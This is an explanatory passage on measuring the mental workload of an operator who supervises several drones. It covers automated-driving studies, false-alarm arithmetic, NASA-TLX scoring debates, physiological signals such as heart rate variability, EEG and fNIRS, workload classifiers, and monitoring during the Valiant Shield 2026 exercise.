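Partly automated driving is one way to test how much workload monitoring creates. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partly automated driving with manual driving. Their workload analysis used 47 results from 26 groups of drivers, half of them on real roads.

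Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in workload. The average difference was 0.04 on a standardised scale where 0.2 counts as small and positive values mean that manual driving was harder. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.15, which makes even a small average saving unlikely. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning studies without a significant effect were less likely to be published, and took this as a further reason to doubt that a difference exists.

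The results depended on how workload was measured. Drivers tended to rate manual driving as harder, by 0.23, but this was not statistically significant. Bodily signals such as heart rate showed no difference. Behavioural tests suggested a slightly higher workload with automation, by 0.13. Nearly all of these tests measured how quickly drivers responded to a signal that came every three to five seconds. A slow response usually means the driver has little capacity to spare, but a bored driver may also respond slowly, so this result is ambiguous.

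Automation reduced rated workload when drivers had something else to do. In five studies that gave drivers a second task during both manual and automated driving, they rated manual driving as clearly harder, by 0.58. In twelve studies without a second task, the difference was only 0.06. The studies with a second task are closer to drone supervision, since an operator with four aircraft always has another one to attend to.

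However, drivers with automation also looked away from the road more, by 0.51. Some of the relief may therefore have come from monitoring less than the system required. This also makes the overall result harder to interpret, because a driver who watches the road less and does something else instead could report an unchanged workload.

An earlier review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), found a much larger reduction. On a scale from 0 to 100%, average workload ratings were 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, and 22.7% in highly automated cars. Drivers in highly automated cars also completed 2.6 times as many tasks on a display as they did when driving manually.

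De Winter and colleagues describe highly automated driving as a mode in which the driver no longer has to watch the road all the time, so their figures are consistent with the idea that much of the workload comes from having to watch. The comparison is imperfect because they counted any car that controlled both steering and speed as highly automated, including some that still required monitoring. The averages also come entirely from drivers' own ratings, and most of the studies took place in simulators.

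This suggests that a better autopilot will save the drone operator little effort if she still has to watch all four aircraft continuously. She gains more if she can safely ignore a drone until it alerts her that it needs help.

### Unreliable automation and false alarms

An operator can safely ignore a drone only if it rarely fails or reliably warns her when it does. Otherwise she has to check its work, and checking can use up the time that the automation saves. If c is the time needed to check a recommendation, r the share of recommendations that are correct, and f the extra time needed to put a wrong one right, then:

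- Average time per decision = c + (1 − r) × f

Suppose a decision takes 20 seconds by hand, checking a recommendation takes 8 seconds and correcting an error takes another 25. If 90% of the recommendations are correct, the average time per decision is 10.5 seconds, about half the manual time. If only 50% are correct, the average is 20.5 seconds, and the operator would be faster without the advice. Even at 90%, one decision in ten takes 33 seconds, which misses a 30-second deadline. If a proper check takes as long as deciding by hand, the automation saves no time, however reliable it is, unless the operator checks less carefully.

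False alarms create work, especially when real targets are rare. Suppose the drones film 300 vehicles an hour, of which three are launchers, and the software flags 90% of the launchers and 5% of the other vehicles. The operator receives about 18 alerts an hour, and 15 of them are false. Checking all 18 takes six minutes at 20 seconds each.

A designer might make the software more sensitive, so that it flags 99% of the launchers but also 15% of the other vehicles. The operator then receives about 48 alerts an hour, which take her 16 minutes to check, and only 6% of them are launchers. For the extra ten minutes of work each hour, she finds one more launcher about every four hours. She may also start to dismiss alerts without looking properly, and could then find fewer launchers than she did with the less sensitive software.

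An operator who suspects that the software misses launchers has to search the video herself, because no alert shows her where to look. Looking at each of the 300 vehicles for three seconds would take 15 minutes an hour, even if the software had missed nothing. If the software almost never misses, she will probably stop searching, and she is then likely to overlook its first miss. People tend to detect later failures better than the first, so a trial with repeated failures can make an operator look more vigilant than she would be on a normal shift.

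A single reliability figure also leaves out how failures happen. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists cases in which automation hides a faulty component, two automatic systems work against each other, or a system operates outside the conditions its designers planned for. It gives the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of automation that worked as designed but received unreliable input. A drone's autopilot could hide wing damage by compensating for it until it no longer can, and then hand the operator an aircraft that is already hard to control.

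The four drones also run the same software, so one cause can make them all unreliable at once. Suppose a dust storm reduces the share of correct recommendations from 90% to 20%, while requests still arrive at two a minute. The average decision now takes 28 seconds, and utilisation rises from 35% to 93%, as high as it was after the 40% rise in the event rate in the queue example. The operator could reduce utilisation to 67% by ignoring the recommendations and deciding by hand, but only if she realises that the errors have a common cause.

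## Rating workload with NASA-TLX

Utilisation shows how busy the drone operator is, but not how much of her mental capacity the work takes. The usual way to find out is to ask her, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (Hart, 1986) describes the questionnaire as the product of three years of research and more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland) reviews 16 experiments in which people rated ten possible sources of workload. Some of the tasks involved supervisory control, so the questionnaire suits her job better than its origin in aviation might suggest.

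### The six scales and the score

The final version has six scales, which NASA defines in its manual roughly as follows.

| Scale | What the operator rates | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required | Low to high |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | Low to high |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure she felt from the rate or pace of events | Low to high |
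| Performance | How successful she thinks she was, and how satisfied she is with that | Good to poor |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to perform as she did | Low to high |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed she felt | Low to high |

Each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The performance scale runs from good to poor so that a higher number always means more workload. NASA's instructions warn that this order has confused some people.

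The operator also weights the scales. She sees all 15 possible pairs, such as effort and mental demand, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5. Then:

- Weighted score = the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15
- Raw score = the sum of the six ratings, divided by 6

Suppose the operator in the valley completes one simulator run at low tempo and one at high tempo. She considers time pressure the largest source of her workload and physical activity the smallest. NASA allows one set of weights for versions of a task that differ mainly in time pressure, so her weights apply to both runs.

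| Scale | Weight | Rating at low tempo | Rating at high tempo | Points added to the weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 4 | 50 | 60 | 2.7 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 5 | 35 | 80 | 15.0 |
| Performance | 2 | 30 | 50 | 2.7 |
| Effort | 3 | 45 | 65 | 4.0 |
| Frustration | 1 | 20 | 45 | 1.7 |
| **Weighted score** | | **39.3** | **65.3** | **26.0** |
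| **Raw score** | | **31.7** | **51.7** | |

Temporal demand accounts for 15 points (58%) of the 26-point rise in the weighted score, and mental demand for only 10%. The change in temporal demand alone would have raised the score from 39.3 to 54.3. Because operators rate pace directly on one item, the total can rise with tempo even when they find each decision hardly any more difficult.

The extra time pressure is still part of her workload. A designer who saw only the 26-point rise might add software to help with difficult decisions, but the six ratings suggest that this operator would gain more from fewer requests or longer deadlines.

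### Weighted or raw

Researchers disagree about whether the weights are worth collecting. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) describe the raw score as the recommended one in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a review for human-computer interaction researchers. They cite a 1991 analysis by Nygren, who concluded that the weighted score varied less between raters because it averaged several scales, and that the weights contributed nothing. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) defends the full procedure because it can give insights that the raw score loses, and because the two scores can differ greatly in particular cases.

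Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, consider the raw score justified only when the six scales matter about equally. They also criticize the original weights, because an operator who makes all 15 choices consistently always gets the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, whatever she thinks the size of the differences is. Her most important scale can never count for more than a third of the total, and her least important one counts for nothing. She can give two scales equal weight only by choosing inconsistently.

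Virtanen and colleagues propose the Swing method as one alternative. She gives the most important scale 100 points and each of the others as many as she thinks it deserves. Suppose she gives temporal demand 100 points, mental demand and effort 30 each, performance and frustration 20 each, and physical demand none. Temporal demand then has half the total weight, and the score rises by 31.5 points between the two runs. The same twelve ratings therefore produce a rise of 20, 26 or 31.5 points, depending on the weighting method. A designer should choose the method before the trial and report all six ratings with the total.

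### More autonomy at the same pace

When autonomy takes over some of the work but events keep the same pace, temporal demand may not fall along with the other ratings. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, had 24 people use a simulated sheepdog in virtual reality to drive a flock of 25 into a pen within 90 seconds. Participants either steered the dog continuously with a joystick or pressed a button to choose a manoeuvre, such as circling the flock or driving it forward, and left the dog to work out its own path.

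With the more autonomous dog, participants penned about 20 animals on average instead of 10. Their raw workload score fell from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale, or by about 11 points on a 100-point scale. Yadav and colleagues suggest that autonomy may mainly have reduced mental demand and effort, while temporal demand stayed similar because both conditions had the same time limit and a similar pace. They analysed only the overall score, so they did not test this explanation.

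Participants penned far fewer animals when the flock was less inclined to stay together, but their workload scores did not change significantly. Yadav and colleagues think that short, game-like trials may narrow the range of ratings. Testing a drone console in 90-second trials could cause the same problem.

### Predicting ratings from the timing of commands

The timing of an operator's commands gives some indication of how she will rate her workload. In the NASA study *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson analysed data from ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones over San Diego. Twice in each 15-minute trial, a temporary no-fly zone blocked a flight corridor, and the pilot had to reroute two or four drones around it. The pilots completed NASA-TLX after each of four trials.

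Chandarana and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a rating fell in the higher or lower half. The models used measures such as the number of route changes a pilot sent and the time until the first one. They were right 76.3% of the time for effort, 74.7% for mental demand, 65.6% for temporal demand and 64.3% for frustration. Guessing would be right about half the time. The time to the first route change was in the best model for each scale, which Chandarana and colleagues take as a sign that workload depends partly on how long operators need to reorient their attention. Temporal demand was harder to predict than effort or mental demand, even though most of the measures were about time.

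These accuracies are probably optimistic, because the team tried every combination of measures and kept the best one for each scale. They also split the data at random, so a model could be tested on the same pilots it was trained on, after partly learning their habits. Because of the pandemic, the pilots spoke their commands to a researcher who operated the controls, which adds talking time to the measurements. Time to first command is still easy to log, and a designer could test whether it gives early warning of overload in operators whose data were not used to build the model.

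### When to ask

Operators can rate their workload during a task, after each segment or at the end. NASA wants them to have some experience of the task before they give the weights, while Virtanen and colleagues think it is probably better to collect weights before ratings. Operators can satisfy both by doing a practice run, then giving the weights, then doing the measured runs.

A single rating at the end of a session can hide short peaks in workload. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Xie and Salvendy that treats workload as a curve with a peak, an average and an accumulated total, which is the area under the curve. All three influence a rating given afterwards, but it is unclear how much each one does. Suppose the operator's workload stays at 39.3 for 50 minutes and rises to 65.3 for ten. The average is only about 44. If her rating follows the average, the ten minutes in which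 she was most likely to miss a veto add about four points to the score.

In a simulator, the designer can pause the task after each segment and ask for ratings while the operator's memory is fresh. After a real mission, the operator can watch a recording that stops at the end of each segment and give ratings then. NASA reports that this replay method lost little information in a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation, where replay ratings correlated highly with ratings given during the task.

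Quick ratings during the task can track a workload peak as it develops. In the Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), the operator rates her current workload on a five-point scale at regular intervals, usually by pressing a button. The prompt is one more event to handle, and she is most likely to ignore it when she is busiest. An analyst who drops the missing answers will underestimate the peaks, so it is better to record each missed prompt with the event rate at that moment.

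### Other rating scales

Other questionnaires ask for less than NASA-TLX, or ask about different things.

| Scale | What the operator does | Main use or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ISA | Gives one rating from 1 to 5, repeatedly | Follows changes during a run but does not explain them |
| Bedford scale | Answers a few yes-or-no questions that lead to one of ten levels of spare capacity | Asks directly whether she could take on more work |
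| Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT) | Rates time load, mental effort and stress at one of three levels each | Has few levels, and she must first rank their combinations |
| Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ) | Rates her use of 17 mental resources, such as short-term memory, from 0 to 4 | Can show which kinds of task compete, but takes longer |
| AV-TLX | Answers 19 questions about automated driving on a seven-point scale | Can separate taking over from supervising |

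Scales with similar names do not necessarily measure the same thing. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues, 2025) tested a new questionnaire on 25 students after a 15-minute simulated drive that alternated between automation and manual control. Its total score correlated with that of NASA-TLX at 0.6, but the correlation between the two temporal demand scales was practically zero. The students gave one set of answers for three takeovers, with warnings of between five seconds and a minute, so they may have had different moments in mind for each questionnaire. Designers interested in tempo should check the item's exact wording before comparing results across studies.

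### How high is too high

No NASA-TLX score marks the point at which an operator becomes overloaded, but published scores can show whether a result is unusual. Babaei and colleagues cite two reviews. Scores averaged 42 in Hertzum's review of 556 papers and ranged from 6.21 to 88.5 in Grier's review of 1,173 scores. The drone operator's 65.3 is well above Hertzum's average, but typical scores vary with the field, the technology and the setting. In two of the samples Grier found, even people who had nothing to do but wait gave average scores of 12.0 and 14.8.

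Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in workload. Babaei and colleagues describe evidence from Estes that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so a given increase in workload changes the rating more in some parts of the scale than in others. A score of 65.3 therefore can't be read as 66% more workload than a score of 39.3.

A designer can instead set a local limit in a simulator. She raises the tempo step by step until trained operators start to miss deadlines or approve requests without checking them, then records how far their ratings have risen from their own low-tempo scores. The limit applies only to that post and that version of the questionnaire. *Design Matters* (2025) warns that differences in how the scales look and how researchers round the answers may bias results, and Taylor investigated the same problem, along with scale reversal, in *Tipping the Scales*.

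### Objections to combining the scales

In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) conclude that the weighted and raw scores, which both combine the scales, are mathematically meaningless. They found that differences on a single scale are usually meaningful for a group, but that one person's ratings can only be ranked. They recommend analysing each scale separately.

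A combined score can mislead. Suppose an operator rates console A at 60 for mental demand and 40 for temporal demand, and console B at 45 and 50. Console A has the higher average, 50 against 47.5, so it appears to impose more workload, even though the operator rated console B higher for temporal demand.

If the operator's ratings show only an order, however, an analyst could just as well relabel the 50 for temporal demand as 60 and keep the 40. Console B would then average 52.5 and score worse, although her opinion has not changed.

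The objection matters less when the scales move together. In the two runs in the valley, five ratings rose and one stayed the same, so high tempo was harder however the analyst combines them. The total becomes unreliable when a new design lowers mental demand but raises temporal demand, as is likely when an operator has more autonomous drones to supervise.

### Differences between raters and odd results

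People also mean different things by workload. According to NASA's instructions, some raters care most about mental or time demands, while others feel that the workload must have been low if they performed well.

Such differences can make a large change in pace hard to detect. Babaei and colleagues had 98 people type with a single key while the computer highlighted groups of letters in turn. The highlight moved every second for one group of participants and every half-second for the other. The faster group needed about twice as many steps per letter, but its average raw score was 48, against 52 for the slower group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Each person experienced only one pace, so had no other to compare it with. In the shepherding experiment, 24 people rated both conditions, which was enough to show a clear difference. The tasks were very different, but the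 contrast favours comparing each operator's own ratings across conditions.

In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself until a voice told them to take control because of a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle. Before the takeover, they had no other task, held a conversation or did a demanding memory task. Surprisingly, drivers rated mental demand, effort and frustration lower after the memory task than after no task, and they thought they had performed better.

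Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching the automation and waiting for a rare emergency is itself demanding, and that the memory task gave drivers something definite to focus on. Drivers may also have neglected the memory task to watch the road, or the takeover may have felt easy compared with what came before it. Skin responses also fell with the memory task, although ratings and bodily signals often disagree. For a drone post, the result means that a quiet watch is a poor baseline for measuring workload, so a trial should also include a moderate tempo.

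### The case for ratings

NASA calls the questionnaire the gold standard for measuring subjective workload, but wide use does not make it valid. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* offers a better defence by treating concepts such as workload as tools for prediction. On this view, a score need not correspond to any single quantity in the operator's mind, as long as it helps predict what she will do.

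The evidence that NASA-TLX scores predict performance is modest. In the typing experiment, higher raw scores correlated only weakly with slower typing (−0.23). The average score was nearly the same after a hard memory task (50.6) as after an easy one (49.9). This differs from the drivers' results, perhaps because Babaei and colleagues explicitly told participants to rate only the typing.

Ratings can also show strain that doesn't appear in performance, as with the veteran and the newcomer who answered the same forty events equally well. To test whether ratings are useful in this way at a particular post, a designer can check whether the operators whose ratings rise most at moderate tempo are the first to miss vetoes when the tempo rises further.

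## Reading workload from the body and from behaviour

Operators rate their workload only when someone asks, and they may misjudge it or hide it. Sensors can record physical signals continuously without interrupting the work, and a log of responses can show how much capacity an operator has left. Designers hope these measures will reveal an overload before it leads to a missed veto. The measures are indirect, however, because each one usually changes with mental effort but also for other reasons.

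| Measure | What the equipment records | Usual change as tempo rises | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Rises | Standing, moving, anticipation |
| Heart rate variability | Differences between successive gaps between heartbeats | Falls | Breathing, talking, posture |
| EEG theta | Electrical rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles a second at the scalp | Rises, mainly at the front | Fatigue, eye movements |
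| EEG alpha | Electrical rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second | Often falls, sometimes rises | Drowsiness, closed eyes, holding items in memory |
| Frontal blood oxygen | Near-infrared light that returns through the forehead | Rises, then may fall | Practice, poor sensor contact |
| Pupil size | Width of the pupil on camera | Widens | Screen brightness, emotion |
| Blinks | Number of blinks and time between them | Fewer during visual work | Dry air, fatigue |
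| Skin conductance | How easily a small current crosses the skin | Rises | Heat, movement, surprise |
| Secondary task | Speed and number of responses to an extra task | Slower and fewer | Boredom, the operator's priorities |

### Heart rate and its variability

Two branches of the nervous system control the heart. The sympathetic branch prepares the body for action and speeds the heart, while the parasympathetic branch slows it and makes the gaps between beats vary. Effort and stress tend to strengthen sympathetic activity and weaken parasympathetic activity, so heart rate should rise and its variability fall.

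RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences, is a common measure of heart rate variability. If four successive gaps between heartbeats last 800, 830, 790 and 820 milliseconds, the differences are 30, −40 and 30 milliseconds. Their squares average 1,133, and the square root of that gives an RMSSD of about 34 milliseconds.

*Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* (Dias, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested these measures on 72 US Air Force clinicians in 26 simulated missions. Teams cared for two or five simulated patients in a parked aircraft. Each clinician wore a chest strap that recorded heartbeats and movement, and completed the NASA-TLX afterwards.

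Median heart rate rose from 81 beats per minute at seated rest to 104 during the simulation, while median RMSSD fell from 34.4 to 20.7 milliseconds. The effect sizes, in standard deviations, were 1.22 and −0.58. All seven measures of movement also rose sharply. But none of the raw heart or movement measures correlated significantly with any workload rating.

RMSSD was linked to workload ratings only after Dias and colleagues adjusted for each person's resting value. Clinicians whose RMSSD was lower than their resting value would predict gave higher ratings of mental and temporal demand. These links were modest, with standardised coefficients of −0.25 for mental demand and −0.23 for temporal demand. Heart rate and a third heart measure, which compares slow and fast fluctuations, still showed no link with the ratings. The team tested 21 pairings of heart measures and ratings, so the RMSSD result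 needs replication before anyone designs a console that relies on it.

Movement helps explain why heart rate did poorly. Heart rate correlated with five of the seven movement measures, while RMSSD correlated with only one. But standing up does not account for the whole change, because 28 clinicians who sat planning their patients' care during a simulated take-off still had heart rates 20 beats per minute higher than at rest. A seated drone operator avoids much of this problem, though she still talks on the radio, and speech alters breathing, which changes heart rate variability.

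Separating work from rest is easier than separating a high tempo from a moderate one. RMSSD fell to almost the same level in the teams with five patients and the teams with two, 21.3 and 20.4 milliseconds. The fall was larger with five patients, 54% against 36%, because those teams had a higher resting value. The two groups contained different people, so the larger fall may not be a response to the extra load.

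RMSSD is also slow. Dias and colleagues calculated it over two-minute windows, each of which would cover twelve requests at six requests a minute. It may therefore show a sustained rush, but it cannot identify which 15-second veto overloaded the operator.

A measurement taken after the work is over may miss the workload. Santana, Pires and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived workload and heart rate variability in elite military pilots*, compared routine flights with formation aerobatics in nine Brazilian Air Force display pilots. The pilots rated temporal demand 29% higher after the aerobatics, but their heart rate variability in the five minutes after landing did not differ significantly between the two. The team had calculated that it needed 27 pilots, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Anticipation can also make heart rate a misleading measure. *Measurement of Mental Workload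 in Clinical Medicine* describes a person whose heart rate rose during the normal phase of a simulation because they expected trouble, then fell when the trouble came.

### Brain rhythms and frontal blood oxygen

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity. Theta rhythms at the front of the head tend to strengthen when people hold information in mind and switch between tasks. Alpha rhythms often weaken when people attend to what they see. Across 24 studies with 723 participants, higher workload increased theta by an average of 0.68 standard deviations and reduced alpha by 0.25.

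The effect can be much smaller when people do several tasks at once, as drone operators do. In *Effects of Mental Workload Manipulation on Electroencephalography Spectrum Oscillation and Microstates*, theta rose by only 0.20 standard deviations from low to high workload. Alpha was higher under high workload at three electrodes, the opposite of the usual pattern.

Memory may explain some of the contradictory results for alpha. In *EEG, Pupil Dilations, and Other Physiological Measures of Working Memory Load*, people memorised short or long strings of letters. Alpha increased with the number of letters while they held the string in memory, but not when they answered a question about it afterwards. An operator who is remembering the positions of three drones while she studies a fourth could therefore produce more alpha, and software designed on the assumption that alpha falls with effort would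 rate her as less busy.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood oxygen by shining light through the forehead. Active brain tissue draws in more blood, which raises the concentration of haemoglobin carrying oxygen and lowers the concentration of haemoglobin without it. The two absorb light differently, so a sensor can estimate both. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* notes that the method tolerates movement well but is most reliable at the forehead, because hair can absorb the light.

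Frontal oxygenation has risen with task load in work close to supervisory control. *NIRS-measured prefrontal cortex activity in neuroergonomics* describes an air traffic control experiment by Ayaz and colleagues in which oxygenation rose with the number of aircraft participants managed (6, 12 or 18). *Mental workload and neural efficiency quantified in the prefrontal cortex using fNIRS* (Causse, Chua and colleagues, 2017) reports that it also rose with difficulty, both in a flight simulator and in laboratory tests.

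Six extra aircraft is a large increase, and smaller ones may be hard to detect. When participants in *An Examination of the Effects of Virtual Reality Training on Spatial Visualization* moved through easy, medium and hard tasks, most of the significant changes in frontal oxygenation were between 0.1 and 0.51 standard deviations. The review *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* reports that earlier work found no link between frontal oxygenation and difficulty in some tasks, including a supervisory control task, and that frontal activity fell as people practised over several days. A threshold set during an operator's first week may therefore be too high a month later, because she would have to work unusually hard to reach it.

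### Eyes and skin

The pupil widens with arousal and mental effort, but it responds more strongly to light. If a drone's camera pans from dark ground to bright sky, the operator's pupils narrow however hard she is working. Researchers running a trial therefore need to record screen brightness or keep it nearly constant.

People tend to blink less when they might miss something on a screen, so blinking tracks visual demands better than other kinds of demand. In *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017), blink counts did not correlate significantly with load in a communications task that required little looking, so an operator overwhelmed by radio calls might still blink at a normal rate.

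Skin conductance depends on sweat glands, which the sympathetic nervous system controls. Its level drifts over minutes, with peaks that last seconds. The peaks are fast enough to match with single events, but Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025) explain in *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing* that they follow almost any stimulus that is new, unexpected or potentially important. A peak after an alert may therefore show only that the operator noticed it.

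### Response time on a secondary task

A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity. She gives priority to her main job and uses whatever attention is left to respond to simple signals, such as a light on the console. If her main job takes more of her capacity, she should respond to the signals more slowly or miss more of them. Her supervisors can then see her spare capacity shrinking while she still responds to every drone on time.

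*Evaluating mental workload during multitasking in simulated flight* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured spare capacity and bodily signals in the same people. Twenty-six students tracked a moving target with a joystick and typed numbers as a secondary task. The experimenters then added a set of dials to watch and, at the highest load, emergencies to handle. Each condition lasted three minutes. The effect sizes below are the change in the mean from two tasks to four, divided by the typical standard deviation.

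| Measure | Two tasks | Three tasks | Four tasks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary-task responses | 104 | 77 | 41 | −2.0 |
| Average tracking error | 21.7 mm | 23.5 mm | 26.1 mm | 0.8 |
| Heart rate, beats per minute | 67.2 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 0.2 |
| RMSSD | 47.1 ms | 46.2 ms | 47.0 ms | 0.0 |

Participants responded to the secondary task about every 1.7 seconds at the lowest load and about every 4.4 seconds at the highest. Their heart rates rose by only two beats per minute, and RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, did not change. Frontal oxygenation was higher with four tasks than with two, but adjacent load levels did not differ significantly. Li and colleagues suggest that heart rate variability responds poorly to gradual increases when the load is already fairly high, and even their easiest condition combined two tasks.

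The size of the secondary-task effect is partly due to the study's design. The emergencies also required participants to look away from the target and press number keys, so they competed with the secondary task for eyes and hands as well as thought. A secondary task that used spoken replies to a tone would interfere less with video work, but it would compete with the radio.

Participants also chose their own priorities. They took an average of 18 seconds to respond to emergencies, and Li and colleagues infer that they put the dials first. In a real cockpit, the emergency would usually have priority, so a drop in secondary responses indicates overload only if the operator has kept to the intended priorities. At low tempo, slow responses can also come from boredom, as in the driving experiments that Vasta and Biondi combined.

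An extra task also takes time. In an experiment with pilots and drones, reported in *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* (Singh, Chanel and Roy, 2021), participants took about six seconds to answer a one-question workload rating. At one prompt a minute, the rating alone would use a tenth of the operator's time. A designer can save most of this time by measuring how quickly the operator responds to something already in the job, such as routine radio checks. Missed checks must stay in the analysis, as must missed rating prompts.

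### Signals that level off or fall

Several experiments suggest that the signal may not keep rising with load, as an alarm threshold requires. Puma, Matton and colleagues (2018), in *Using theta and alpha band power to assess cognitive workload*, gave 20 people between one and four tasks at once, using a test common in airline pilot recruitment. Theta and alpha power rose as the number of tasks went from one to three, then levelled off when performance dropped. The best performers had the lowest power in both bands.

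Dybvik and colleagues had 30 people play Tetris for four minutes at a time while switching off alarms. In one version, the blocks fell faster and faster. Frontal brain activation increased with workload up to a threshold and then decreased. The team suggests that mental fatigue or disengagement may explain the decrease. Heart and skin signals differed little between conditions, although participants performed much better in the easy game than in the hard one.

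Bracken, Endsley and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Cognitive Workload Assessment and Combined Metrics of Performance*, describe the same reversal in frontal blood flow, which increases with engagement and falls once a task becomes too difficult and the person disengages. Measures can also lose sensitivity at different levels of difficulty. *Investigating mental workload-induced changes in cortical oxygenation and frontal theta activity* added memory tasks to simulated flights and found that oxygenation could not distinguish the two hardest levels, while theta could not distinguish the two easiest.

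The reversal does not appear in every experiment. Frontal oxygenation was still rising with 18 aircraft and in Li and colleagues' four-task condition. Some participants may never have reached their limit, because researchers use "high workload" for very different tempos. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies that used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simulation of cockpit tasks. The median rate was 3 events a minute at low workload and 23.5 at high workload, but the ranges overlapped, with low conditions going up to 17.2 events a minute and high ones starting at 9.

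A simple alarm would fail if the signal fell when the operator became overloaded. Suppose an operator's frontal signal is 30 units above rest at two requests a minute and 60 units at four. At six a minute, she starts to let requests expire and the signal drops to 35. An alarm set at 50 sounds at four requests a minute but stops at six, when she most needs help. Software that used the alarm to decide when to take over tasks would return them to her at that moment. Lowering the threshold to 30 would catch the overload but also set off the alarm at normal tempo.

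A signal of 35 units can mean that the operator is working comfortably or that she has given up, and the log of requests shows which. Once the signal crosses the threshold, an alarm could stay on until the event rate drops and the operator is meeting her deadlines again. A second rule could trigger the alarm whenever the signal falls while missed requests increase.

### Accuracy with new people and at later times

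Many systems combine signals in a classifier, a program that learns from examples to label each stretch of work as high or low workload. Its accuracy depends heavily on how researchers test it. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, 14 people flew a simulated search and rescue mission while cooperating with three drones. Every 21 to 24 seconds, the drones prompted them to check whether a set of images contained a person. Harder missions had sharper turns, closer no-fly zones and more numbers to remember.

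When Singh and colleagues mixed each person's data from the whole session and picked test samples at random, the best classifiers were right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Heart measures alone did as well as heart, brain and eye measures together. Accuracy dropped significantly when the training and test data came from different parts of the session. With that separation, a classifier tested on people it had not been trained on was right 59.8% of the time, more often than one trained on the same person's earlier data.

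Randomly sampling training and test data from the same session overstates a classifier's accuracy because neighbouring samples resemble each other. Electrodes dry out, people tire and signals drift, so the classifier can learn to recognise a period of the session instead of the workload. An operational system always has to classify data recorded after its training data.

When overload is rare, most alarms are false even if the software is 75% accurate. Suppose an operator is overloaded for six minutes in an hour, and the software judges every minute and is equally accurate whether or not the operator is overloaded. On average, it detects 4.5 of the six overloaded minutes and raises 13.5 false alarms, so only a quarter of its alarms are right. At 59.8% accuracy, about one in seven is right.

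### Valiant Shield 2026

The US military tried this kind of monitoring during Valiant Shield 2026, a large exercise in the Pacific. According to U.S. Pacific Command's *Measuring the Mind of the Warfighter* (2026), battle managers at Andersen Air Force Base in Guam wore wrist sensors while responding to simulated attacks on the island. The sensors recorded skin conductance, heart rate variability, movement and temperature. At Misawa in Japan, where computer-generated versions of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft took part, a second researcher collected data from F-35 pilots and studied how pilots worked with uncrewed aircraft.

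The exercise showed that researchers can collect such data in a secure command post. Wireless devices were not allowed, so engineers removed the radio parts and connected the sensors by cable. Sandro Scielzo, the industry researcher who ran the work in Guam, watched workload estimates in real time and marked the peaks on a timeline of the battle. In debriefs, teams could compare those peaks with moments when performance dropped and ask whether one person's role should be split.

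The exercise did not establish that the estimates were right. U.S. Pacific Command does not report the number of participants, any accuracy figures or how many errors followed a peak. The researchers also had to adapt the classifier from work with pilots to battle managers, who do a different job. Singh and colleagues' results are a reason to expect lower accuracy after such a change.

Scielzo saw peaks when battle managers talked and moved items on screen while others spoke to them. The managers could plausibly have been overloaded at these moments, but speech and arm movements also affect wrist sensors. Comparing these moments with easy periods in which the managers talked just as much would help separate the two explanations.

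Scielzo argues that sensors remove the individual bias in self-reports, since some people insist they are fine at breaking point and others exaggerate minor stress. Sensors avoid that problem, but people's physiological responses also differ. He also observed that self-reported workload rose as the scenarios became harder, while team cohesion and performance improved. The teams may have adapted well or simply learned from practice. In either case, they were coping with the high workload, and an alarm based on workload alone would have interrupted them.

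### Sensitive measures that disagree

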